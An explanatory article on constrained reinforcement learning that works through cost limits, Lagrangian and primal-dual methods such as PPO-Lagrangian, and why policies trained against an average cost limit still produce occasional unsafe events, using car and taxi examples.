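# Lagrangian and primal-dual methods for constrained reinforcement learning, and why they tolerate occasional safety violations

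## Markov decision processes, costs and cost limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures something the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or energy use. The system must then earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit. The most common methods, called Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, give the cost an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier. They alternate between improving the system's behaviour at the current weight and adjusting the weight. The limit usually applies to an average over many runs, so a system can meet it and still occasionally have a collision. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect and, if so, where to fix it.

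### A car at a junction

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. For a driverless car turning across oncoming traffic at a junction without lights, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including the position and speed of the car and every vehicle nearby. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as wait, creep forward or go. Each action leads to a new state, partly by chance, since an oncoming driver may brake or speed up. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

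A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the car chooses its actions. It may be random, for instance "if the gap is six seconds, go with probability 0.9". In current systems the policy is often a neural network. An *episode* is one complete run, here from the stop line to the far side of the junction. After each action the car receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose to express the task. Suppose the car loses 1 point for every second at the junction and gains 20 for completing the turn. A four-second crossing then earns 16 points.

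The same policy earns different totals on different days, because the traffic differs. Its *expected return*, J_r, is the average over all the episodes it could produce:

J_r(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E stands for the average, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 per second, 20 points received after four seconds count as about 19.2. From here on, the junction example has no discounting (γ = 1).

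Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest J_r. The rewards above don't depend on near misses, so a policy of darting into the first gap the car finds may well score highest.

### A separate cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal beside the reward. After each action the car also receives a *cost*, c_t. Let it be 1 for every second in which the car is within a metre of another road user, and 0 otherwise. The expected cumulative cost, J_c, is the total cost of an episode averaged over all the episodes that the policy could produce, just as J_r is for reward. The designer sets a *cost limit*, d, and the problem becomes:

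maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

With d = 0.1, the car may spend an average of one second too close to someone per ten crossings. A *violation* occurs when a policy's J_c exceeds d. Each second too close, or each collision, is an *unsafe event*, and a policy can produce unsafe events without a violation.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning without unacceptable errors. As in the junction example, the cost in its simulated robot tasks is by default 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other step. A human chooses the limit d. A designer can also set several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for closeness to vehicles and one for hard braking.

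The limit covers only what the cost function measures. If the cost function leaves out cyclists, a car can pass within inches of them and satisfy every limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

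When a limit applies to an average, the best policy may have to choose at random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the mathematician Eitan Altman with the general result that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy depends only on the present state but may need to be random. Suppose the car at the junction can go early, which takes four seconds on average and gives J_r = 16 and J_c = 0.2, or wait for a long gap, which takes eight seconds and gives J_r = 12 and J_c = 0. Going early every time breaks the limit of 0.1, while waiting every time stays well within it. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives J_r = 14 and J_c = 0.1, which is the highest J_r that any mixture of the two can reach within the limit. The car then meets the limit even though it goes early on half of its crossings.

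### Where the formalism came from

Operations researchers developed Markov decision processes in the 1950s, and limits on side quantities followed soon after. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, can solve such problems even with many side constraints. Dynamic programming, the usual method, works poorly with such constraints. The unknowns in the linear program are x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state s. Total reward is then the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a), and total cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a), so a cost limit adds one linear inequality.

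Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the theory a unified treatment, and later work on safe reinforcement learning usually starts from it. Much of the theory's motivation came from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data at once and must meet different bounds on delay, lost data and throughput for each. Limiting an average makes sense there, since losing an occasional packet doesn't ruin a telephone call. Researchers kept the practice of limiting averages when they applied the formalism to robots and cars.

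### Four kinds of limit

A designer can limit quantities other than the average cost. In the formulas below, C is the total cost of one episode, so J_c = E[C].

A limit on **expected cumulative cost** holds down the average total over all episodes:

E[C] ≤ d

A **chance constraint** holds down the probability that an episode contains any unsafe event at all:

P(an unsafe event occurs at some step) ≤ δ

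A limit on **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) holds down the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C, over the worst fraction α of episodes] ≤ κ

A **state-wise constraint** holds down the cost at every single step, with certainty:

P(c_t ≤ ξ at every step t) = 1

CVaR comes from finance, where it is the expected return of a portfolio in its worst α × 100% of cases (*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The meaning of α varies between papers. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) treats it as a confidence level and defines CVaR using the value at risk, the threshold at which the tail of bad outcomes begins. Readers comparing figures across papers need to check whether α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of episodes or the worst 95%.

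Two invented policies show how much the four limits can differ. Out of every 1,000 crossings, the car spends four seconds too close to someone in 25 crossings under policy A, and one second too close in 100 crossings under policy B. In the remaining crossings, it never gets too close.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost at most 0.1 | 0.1: met | 0.1: met |
| Probability of any unsafe event at most 5% | 2.5%: met | 10%: broken |
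| Average over the worst 1% of crossings at most 2 | 4: broken | 1: met |
| No cost at any step | broken | broken |

The two policies have the same average cost. A does better under the chance constraint because it errs rarely, and B does better under the CVaR limit because its errors are short.

The first two limits coincide in the special case where the only cost is 1 for a collision, a collision ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The total cost is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a collision. With discounting the match is only approximate, since at γ = 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Outside this case, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a chance constraint without being equivalent to it.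 This is because the probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability below 5%, though this may be more cautious than the task requires. Policy A, with an expected number of 0.1, fails this stricter test but comfortably meets the chance constraint.

A limit on total cost is different from a limit on average total cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must not use more energy before the next charging station than it has in its battery. If the designer only limits average consumption to the battery's capacity, the car may run out of charge on many trips. The driver needs the total to stay within the limit on every trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024)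 lists this as one of seven separate formulations, which it sorts by whether safety must hold on average or almost surely, that is, with probability 1. Almost-sure formulations usually give more safety but less reward.

Most research nevertheless uses expected cumulative cost, largely for mathematical convenience. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the cost having the same form as the reward, which lets the two be combined into a single sum. Kushwaha and colleagues assume it through most of their survey because it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory. But their examples of state-wise constraints, which must hold at every moment, include collision avoidance in driving as well as torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can wreck the hardware. By their own account, then, the standard formulation does not match what people want from a car.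 Methods for the other three limits exist, but they are more difficult or achieve less reward.

### During training and after deployment

Training produces a long series of policies, each a small revision of the one before, and the early ones act almost at random. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the simulated robots built by Ray and colleagues, describes a factory arm that flails at the start of training and could hit people working nearby. Any interim policy with an expected cost above d counts as a violation during training. How much this matters depends on how the system is trained. In a simulator a collision hurts nobody, and a system that learns only from recorded data does not act at all while it learns. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to prove too crude for tasks involving people, and expected more training to move into the real world.

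After training, the developer normally fixes one policy and deploys it. If its expected cost is at or below d, the policy satisfies the constraint, but unsafe events continue at the rate the limit permits. A fleet that makes 10,000 crossings a day under a limit of 0.1 can spend about 1,000 seconds a day too close to other road users and still comply. Removing these events requires a lower limit or a different kind of limit, not better convergence in training.

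The two problems need different measurements. For the final policy, Ray and colleagues estimate J_c and compare it with d. For training, they use the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps the system took. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which can also be compared with d. They concede that a run that swings between an expected cost of 0 and one of 0.2 has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 0.1, though the first is plainly less desirable.

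According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, algorithms built on cumulative limits are typically designed to be safe once training has converged, while those with safety guarantees during training mostly use state-wise limits. Mestres and colleagues likewise find that the usual methods for cumulative limits, including primal-dual ones, generally don't guarantee safety during training.

### The multiplier as a price

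A Lagrange multiplier turns a limit into a price. Suppose a baker may use a shared oven for 40 hours a week, and that h hours of baking bring in a profit of 100h − h² pounds. Without the limit the baker would bake for 50 hours, where this profit is highest. Now let the owner of the oven drop the limit, charge λ pounds for each hour above 40 and pay the baker λ pounds for each hour below it. The university course notes *Lagrange dual problem* describe the same bargain for a firm that can buy its way past a limit or sell the part it does not use. The baker now maximises

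100h − h² − λ(h − 40)

The baker still bakes for 50 hours at a price of zero, but for 45 at £10 and 40 at £20. At £20, no money changes hands and the baker chooses to stay within the old limit. That price also measures how much the limit restricts profit, since a forty-first hour would add about £19. A limit of 60 hours would not have reduced profit, so the right price would have been zero.

OpenAI explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets a fixed fine that is too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets a limit on the collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets that limit.

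For the car at the junction, the priced problem is to maximise

J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0

Going early scores 16 − 0.1λ and waiting scores 12 + 0.1λ. When λ is below 20, the best policy is to go early every time, and when it is above 20, the best policy is to wait every time. At 20 both score 14, and so does every mixture of the two, including the coin toss that meets the limit exactly. The baker's price led to a single answer because each further hour of baking was worth less than the last. The car has no such diminishing return, so the right λ leaves a tie, and a small error in λ can switch the best policy between always going early and always waiting.

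Total reward and total cost are both sums over steps, so the penalty can be applied each second by replacing the reward r_t with r_t − λc_t. This penalizes unsafe states but doesn't forbid them. At λ = 20, a second too close to another vehicle loses as many points as a completed turn earns. But a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a second lowers the expected score by only 0.2 points, while waiting one more second lowers it by a whole point. So even if waiting one second would remove that risk, the policy that goes without waiting scores higher.

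## How a primal-dual algorithm works and where violations come from

When the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for unsafe behaviour, is exactly right, the car at the junction scores the same whether it goes early or waits, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine how often it should go early. The designer also doesn't know the right multiplier in advance, so primal-dual methods search for the multiplier and the policy together. This search causes some, but not all, of the unsafe behaviour.

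In a simpler example than the junction, a driverless taxi can drive each trip using one of two policies. The cautious policy earns a reward of 6 and never has an unsafe event. The hasty policy earns 10 but has an unsafe event, such as a near miss, on one trip in ten. Each unsafe event has a cost of 1, and the limit d on the average cost per trip is 0.02, or two events per 100 trips. The best policy within the limit is to be hasty on 20% of trips, chosen at random. Its average cost is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and its average reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

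### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The *Lagrangian* is the priced objective of the junction example, treated as a function of both the policy and the price:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The policy π is the *primal variable* and the multiplier λ is the *dual variable*. In the taxi example, L is 10 − 0.08λ for the hasty policy and 6 + 0.02λ for the cautious one.

The *dual function* g(λ) is the highest score that any policy can reach at a given price:

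g(λ) = max over all π of L(π, λ)

For the taxi, g(0) = 10, g(20) = 8.4, g(40) = 6.8 and g(60) = 7.2. None of these is below 6.8, the best reward within the limit, because the λ term never lowers the score of a policy with J_c − d ≤ 0. Each g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward that a compliant policy can earn. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, which here is λ* = 40.

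Searching for λ is much easier than searching for a policy. There is only one λ per limit, however large the neural network. For any fixed policy, L is a straight line in λ, and g is the maximum of these lines at each λ, so g is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. Its slope at a given λ is d − J_c, where J_c is the cost of the policy that scores best at that λ. Moving downhill therefore means raising λ when J_c is above the limit d and lowering λ when J_c is below it.

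The policy and the price fit together at a *saddle point*, a pair (π*, λ*) for which no other policy scores higher at the price λ*, and no other price gives π* a lower score:

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ)

The 20% mixture and λ = 40 form a saddle point. The mixture's cost equals the limit, so its score is 6.8 for every λ. The hasty policy also scores 6.8 at λ = 40, but raising λ would lower its score, so it isn't part of a saddle point.

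### Why the duality gap is zero

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best reward a compliant policy can earn. If the taxi had to drive every trip the same way, the best compliant policy would be the cautious one, with a reward of 6. The lowest upper bound would still be 6.8, so the gap would be 0.8. Letting the taxi choose at random how to drive each trip closes the gap.

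The same thing happens in constrained Markov decision processes generally, but it is harder to see because reward and cost are not simple functions of the probabilities in a policy. A car that tosses a coin between a hasty and a cautious policy at every step, instead of once per trip, will start some trips hastily and finish them cautiously, and the result may be better or worse than the average of the two policies. Derman and Klein's linear program avoids this difficulty because its unknowns are the expected frequencies x(s, a) of each action a in each state s, and reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of the frequencies of two policies belongs to some third policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′. The problem is then a linear program, which has no duality gap if its best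 value is finite.

Altman's book contains the classical result, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous states and actions, where there are infinitely many unknowns. The proof examines how the best reward changes with the limit. Averaging the frequencies of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy with the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. The best reward at the limit halfway between is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, which makes the curve of best reward against limit concave. For the taxi, the curve is 6 + 40d up to d = 0.1 and flat at 10 after that. At each point on a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve and lies nowhere below it, and the slope of that line is the right Lagrange multiplier. At d = 0.02 the slope is 40, so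 relaxing the limit to 0.03 would add 0.4 to the reward. If policies could not be mixed, the curve would jump from 6 to 10 at d = 0.1, and no such line could touch it at d = 0.02.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured curves like these by training policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then plotting return against cost. The slope differed between tasks and along the curve of a single task, so a multiplier that suits one cost limit can be wrong for another on the same task.

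The theorem of Paternain and colleagues also requires the *Slater condition*: at least one policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare. The cautious taxi does, since its cost is 0 and the limit is 0.02. The condition also keeps the right price finite. If some policy π̄ has a cost at least ξ below the limit, then, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show,

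λ* ≤ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π̄)) / ξ

For the taxi this is (6.8 − 6) / 0.02 = 40, which equals λ*. The less room a policy can leave below the limit, the larger λ may need to be. With a limit of zero there is no room, and any λ of 40 or more solves the taxi's dual problem. Because J_c − d can then never be negative, an algorithm that follows the slope of g can raise λ but never lower it. If no policy could meet the limit, λ would rise forever.

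Neural networks reopen the gap slightly, because they can't represent every possible policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times a factor that grows with the Lagrange multiplier, where ε measures the network's error in imitating any given policy. A flexible enough network can make this loss arbitrarily small. They concede, however, that commonly used networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a typical case, a small network whose actions follow a bell curve of the same width in every state. A single bell curve is poorly suited to choosing between "go now" and "wait", because the best policy may need to use both actions but none in between.

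The gap can also reopen when the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants a policy that meets the limit under the worst ones in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap can be positive but vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.

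Even with no gap, knowing λ* may not reveal the best policy, because other policies can tie with it at λ*. The taxi has such a tie at λ = 40, as the car at the junction does at λ = 20. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that these ties are widespread. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic best policy. The best policy within the limit often has to be random, and it must then tie at λ* with a deterministic one.

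### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues included PPO-Lagrangian among the algorithms they tested on Safety Gym. It adds a learned multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training algorithm from 2017 that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts its appeal down to how little existing code it changes. Each round of training has four steps:

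1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate J_r and J_c by averaging the episode totals. For each recorded action, also estimate a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c, meaning how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Two further networks, called critics, supply the estimates of what is usual.
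3. Adjust the policy so that actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c become more likely and those with a low value less likely.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size that the designer chooses.

Step 4 moves λ down the slope of the dual function and takes the maximum with zero to keep λ from becoming negative. A negative λ would reward the car for danger. *Lagrangian Methods* from OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives sample settings of 20,000 steps per round and 10 million steps in total. With these settings, λ changes only 500 times during training.

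Implementations differ from this outline in small ways that affect safety. According to OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, step 3 uses (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), so a large λ reduces the weight on reward instead of making the whole update larger. At λ = 40, reward has a weight of 1/41 and cost a weight of 40/41. Some programs run step 4 before step 3, including the modified version of OmniSafe in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*. In both orders, J_c comes from an earlier policy's episodes. The modified version also adjusts λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of past ones. Its first step is the same size whether the policy is slightly over the limit or ten times over it.

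The designer must also choose the starting value of λ and the step size η. According to OmniSafe, large values may lead to low reward and small ones to violations, and the right compromise varies by task.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, an early deep-learning version of the method. RCPO trains a single critic on the penalised reward r_t − λc_t and updates λ from sampled values of the constrained quantity. The critic changes fastest, the policy more slowly and λ most slowly. The theory requires the step size for λ to become vanishingly small relative to the policy's, so that the policy always has time to adapt to the current value of λ.

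Paternain and colleagues go further in their own algorithm and train the policy until it is almost optimal for each value of λ before they change λ. They acknowledge that this can take too much computation, and that a common alternative is to update the policy and λ in parallel. They tested their approach on a grid with two bridges, where the shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge that the policy had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each value of λ, the duality gap practically vanished. With one small policy improvement per round instead, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero instead of reaching it.

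### The taxi in training

Suppose we train the taxi with η = 100 and λ starting at 1. For simplicity, we assume that step 2 measures J_c exactly and step 3 always finds the best policy for the current λ. The hasty policy scores higher when λ is below 40, and the cautious one when it is above 40. Each round with the hasty policy raises λ by 100 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 8, and each round with the cautious policy lowers it by 100 × 0.02 = 2.

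| Round | λ during the round | Policy | J_c | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1, 9, 17, 25, 33 | hasty | 0.1 | +8 each time |
| 6 | 41 | cautious | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | 39 | hasty | 0.1 | +8 |
| 8 to 11 | 47, 45, 43, 41 | cautious | 0 | −2 each time |
| 12 | 39 | hasty | 0.1 | +8 |

From round 7 onwards, the pattern repeats, with one hasty policy followed by four cautious ones. The average cost over each cycle is 0.1/5 = 0.02, exactly the limit, and the average reward is 6.8, the best possible within that limit. But the hasty policy's cost is five times the limit, and the cautious policies each earn less than 6.8.

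The average cost meets the limit in the long run because λ accumulates past excesses over the limit. As long as λ never reaches zero, its total rise since the start equals η times the total excess. The taxi's λ never goes above 47, so the total excess never goes above (47 − 1)/100 = 0.46, however long training lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, that averages less than 0.0005 per round. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues similarly describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the system has fallen short of its requirement.

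They also show the cycle in a simulation where a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. As the multipliers rose and fell, the policy in one region jumped between never staying and always staying. Neither policy met the requirement, but the robot's time there averaged exactly one third over the whole run. They conclude that it is not safe in general to stop a primal-dual method at some round and treat that round's policy as nearly optimal.

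The taxi's total violation therefore depends on how it is counted. *Soft* cumulative violation lets rounds under the limit offset rounds over it, and it sums to zero over each of the taxi's cycles. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Jain, Vaswani and colleagues, 2022) sets out to bound an average constraint violation of this kind. *Hard* cumulative violation adds up only the excesses, so it keeps growing by 0.08 per cycle.

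The number of violations also depends on which policy the developer deploys. The *averaged policy*, which picks at random from all the policies that training produced, would drive almost as well as the best mixture, but it requires storing every network from every round, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call impractical. Developers normally deploy the *last iterate*, the single policy that exists when training stops. For the taxi, that policy has a one in five chance of being the hasty one, which would cause about 100,000 unsafe events in a million trips, while the limit permits 20,000. A developer can avoid this by testing several late policies and keeping one that meets the limit, but for the taxi this means deploying the cautious policy and giving up 0.8 of reward on every trip.

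A smaller step size doesn't stop the cycling. With η = 10, λ takes 49 hasty rounds to reach 40 instead of five. It then stays within one point of 40, but one policy in five is still hasty. The taxi is an extreme case because it has only two ways to drive. In a task with diminishing returns, like the baker's, a slightly higher λ would lead to slightly more caution, and λ could settle.

Unsafe behaviour in this kind of training has three separate sources, and each calls for a different response. First, the limit itself permits some unsafe events. Second, the Lagrange multiplier rises only after a violation has occurred. Third, unlike in the taxi example so far, the algorithm in practice has to estimate costs from a limited number of trips.

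### Unsafe events that the limit permits

Even if training produced exactly the 20% mixture, the taxi would have about 20,000 unsafe events in a million trips and would be within its limit, like the fleet at the junction.

The algorithm will not normally leave any of this allowance unused. At a saddle point,

λ*(J_c(π*) − d) = 0

At a saddle point, either the Lagrange multiplier is zero or the policy's cost equals the limit. This condition is called *complementary slackness*. If the cost were below the limit while the multiplier was positive, the multiplier term would add to the policy's score, and lowering the multiplier would reduce that score. This contradicts the definition of a saddle point, where the multiplier already minimizes the score. So whenever the limit reduces the reward, the best policy uses all of it. In the taxi example, each permitted unsafe event allows ten hasty trips,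 which together earn 40 points more than ten cautious ones, so a policy loses 40 points for each event it leaves unused.

With a limit of 0.15, which even the hasty policy meets, the right multiplier would be zero, as it was for the baker with a limit of 60 hours. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for automated driving, uses this relation to judge how safe a situation is. Its method learns a separate multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero means the car is safe, and a positive, finite one means it is on the boundary of safety. The program treats a multiplier above a set threshold as infinite, which means the constraint can't be met.

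Tessler and colleagues used RCPO to train six simulated robots to keep average motor torque below 25%, and five used about all of that allowance. Those five finished between 24% and 27%, with three slightly above the limit. The four-legged "Ant" finished well below it, at about 15%. Fixed penalties gave much less predictable results. With a multiplier of 0.1, for instance, the humanoid used 28.5% torque and the one-legged hopper used 15.7%.

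A stricter limit reduces these events in proportion. With d = 0.001, the taxi would have about 1,000 of them in a million trips and a reward of 6.04.

### A price that rises too late

Step 4 raises λ only when the measured cost is already above the limit. It doesn't predict violations, so the penalty increases only after one has occurred. In the taxi's training, violations occurred in the first five rounds, while λ climbed from 1 to 41, and then once per cycle.

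Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this the "dual-lag effect". The policy is unsafe while the multiplier λ is still small and too cautious once λ has grown large. Spoor and colleagues attribute the resulting oscillation to λ adding up past violations. After a long run of violations, λ stays high for some time after the policy has become safe, then falls until the policy becomes unsafe again.

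The taxi example understates the delay because it assumes that the policy adapts to a new price immediately. PPO is designed to limit how far a policy can change in one round. Suppose instead that the taxi's policy always matches the price from five rounds earlier. Once λ passes 40, the taxi stays hasty for another five rounds while λ climbs to 85. It then drives cautiously for 28 rounds, until λ falls to 29, and the next hasty spell lasts seven rounds. The average cost over the cycle is still exactly 0.02, but the violations now come seven in a row, and a developer who looked at any ten consecutive rounds could easily misjudge how safe the taxi is.

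Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this delay in their robot simulation. In one run of 400,000 short episodes, it took about 382,000 episodes for the multiplier to pass the value at which the policy should have changed, but the policy didn't change until about episode 390,000. In the meantime the multiplier kept growing, and the temporary violations were larger than in a version that had learned a policy for every multiplier value beforehand and could switch immediately.

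On 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's average excess over the cost limit at the end of training was 2.6% of that of plain PPO, which ignores costs. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of plain PPO's. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes cost that the limit permits, but a final policy that nearly meets the limit doesn't imply a safe training run. PPO-Lagrangian's return was also lower, at 24% of plain PPO's. Several research groups have proposed faster or smoother rules for changing λ, which address the delay but don't change what the limit permits.

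### Costs estimated from a limited number of trips

In the taxi example, J_c was known exactly. A real algorithm estimates it in step 2 from the latest batch of episodes, and the estimate can be far off because unsafe events are usually rare. Suppose a policy's true cost is 0.04, twice the limit, and a batch has 100 independent trips with at most one unsafe event each. About 23% of batches will contain two events or fewer, so the policy will appear to comply and λ will stay the same or fall. Conversely, a policy exactly at the limit will have three or more events in about 32% of batches, and λ will then rise even though the policy complies.

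These errors cancel out in the long run because the estimate is right on average. At any given moment, though, λ may be too low, which may make the policy unsafe. Larger batches reduce the error. With 10,000 trips, a policy at twice the limit would almost never appear compliant. But larger batches also mean more trips between updates to λ, so for a developer who trains on real roads, reducing the estimation error lengthens the delay.

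Jain and colleagues allow for this source of violations in their theoretical work. They aim only for a policy whose cost is within a small tolerance of the limit, partly because of sampling errors. Their bound on the average violation includes the error in the estimated action values, multiplied by a factor that exceeds 100 when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, and typical errors should do less harm, but small errors at each step can still add up over a long episode.

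The difficulty grows as the limit gets stricter. Suppose the limit is one unsafe event per million trips and the policy causes ten. About 90% of 10,000-trip batches will then contain no unsafe event, and λ will fall after each of them. When a batch does contain an event, the estimated rate is at least 100 per million, and λ rises by at least 99 times as much as it falls after a batch without one. The same uncertainty affects the test of a finished policy, because a policy at the limit and one at ten times the limit would both usually complete 10,000 trips without an unsafe event.

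## The view that limiting the average cost is the right requirement

A taxi that exactly meets its cost limit still has near misses. On one view, this is not a fault in the method, because the designer chooses the acceptable rate of unsafe events and training looks for the best policy that keeps to it. Ray and colleagues defended this approach at length when they proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for safe exploration. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task and that a limit is the natural way to do so, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm.

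Most of their arguments favour a limit over a fixed penalty, and would support a limit on the worst cases just as well as one on the average. Ray and colleagues mention that the framework extends to chance constraints and CVaR. The case for limiting the average in particular depends much more on the application.

### Limits instead of fixed penalties

Safety engineers identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and keep the system away from them. Ray and colleagues cite NASA's safety requirements as an example and argue that constraints express this practice directly. A single reward function instead combines avoiding hazards with succeeding at the task, so the designer has to choose a penalty that balances the two. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns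 unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

In the taxi example, the right penalty was 40 per near miss. Suppose fares rise, so that a hasty trip earns 14 instead of 10. The acceptable rate of near misses stays the same, but the right penalty rises to 80. With the old penalty of 40, the taxi would drive hastily on every trip and have five times as many near misses as the limit allows. A designer who had set a limit would not need to change it. OpenAI describes the advantage as letting designers pick outcomes while algorithms work out the trade-offs.

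*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same difficulty in an experiment that rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned a high reward but incurred a massive cost. A penalty of 5 kept the cost down, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

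Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning in general. In one experiment, they wanted a neural network with at least half its parameters equal to zero. They tuned a fixed penalty by bisection and needed seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. A constrained method can do this in a single run.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or above. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a learned multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. With the multiplier, the classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest.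 They concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked. They argue, however, that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size only leads to a poor solution of the original one. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where rare unsafe events make the cost harder to measure.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that in some problems no fixed penalty works. Rewritten as a maximisation, their example is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90°, with a reward of 1 − cos x and a cost of sin x. If the cost limit is 0.5, the best choice is 30°, which gives a reward of 0.13. But the penalised score is

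1 − cos x − λ sin x

For any λ below 1, this score is highest at 90°, where the cost is twice the limit. For any λ above 1, it is highest at 0°, where the reward is zero. At λ = 1, 0° and 90° both score 0 and the right answer, 30°, scores −0.37, so no value of λ makes 30° the highest-scoring angle.

This argument is weaker in constrained reinforcement learning, because policies can choose at random. Tossing a coin between 0° and 90° would give an average reward of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.5, far better than 30°. Paternain and colleagues observe that when there is no duality gap, fixed penalties and limits lead to the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost. Each limit therefore has a matching penalty, and the advantage of a primal-dual method is that the designer doesn't have to search for it.

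But even the right penalty may only produce a tie, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no fixed weighting can ensure that training finds a policy that meets their robot's requirement. Ordinary primal-dual methods have the same weakness. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the multiplier before their method found 30°, and they acknowledge that damping adds more settings to tune.

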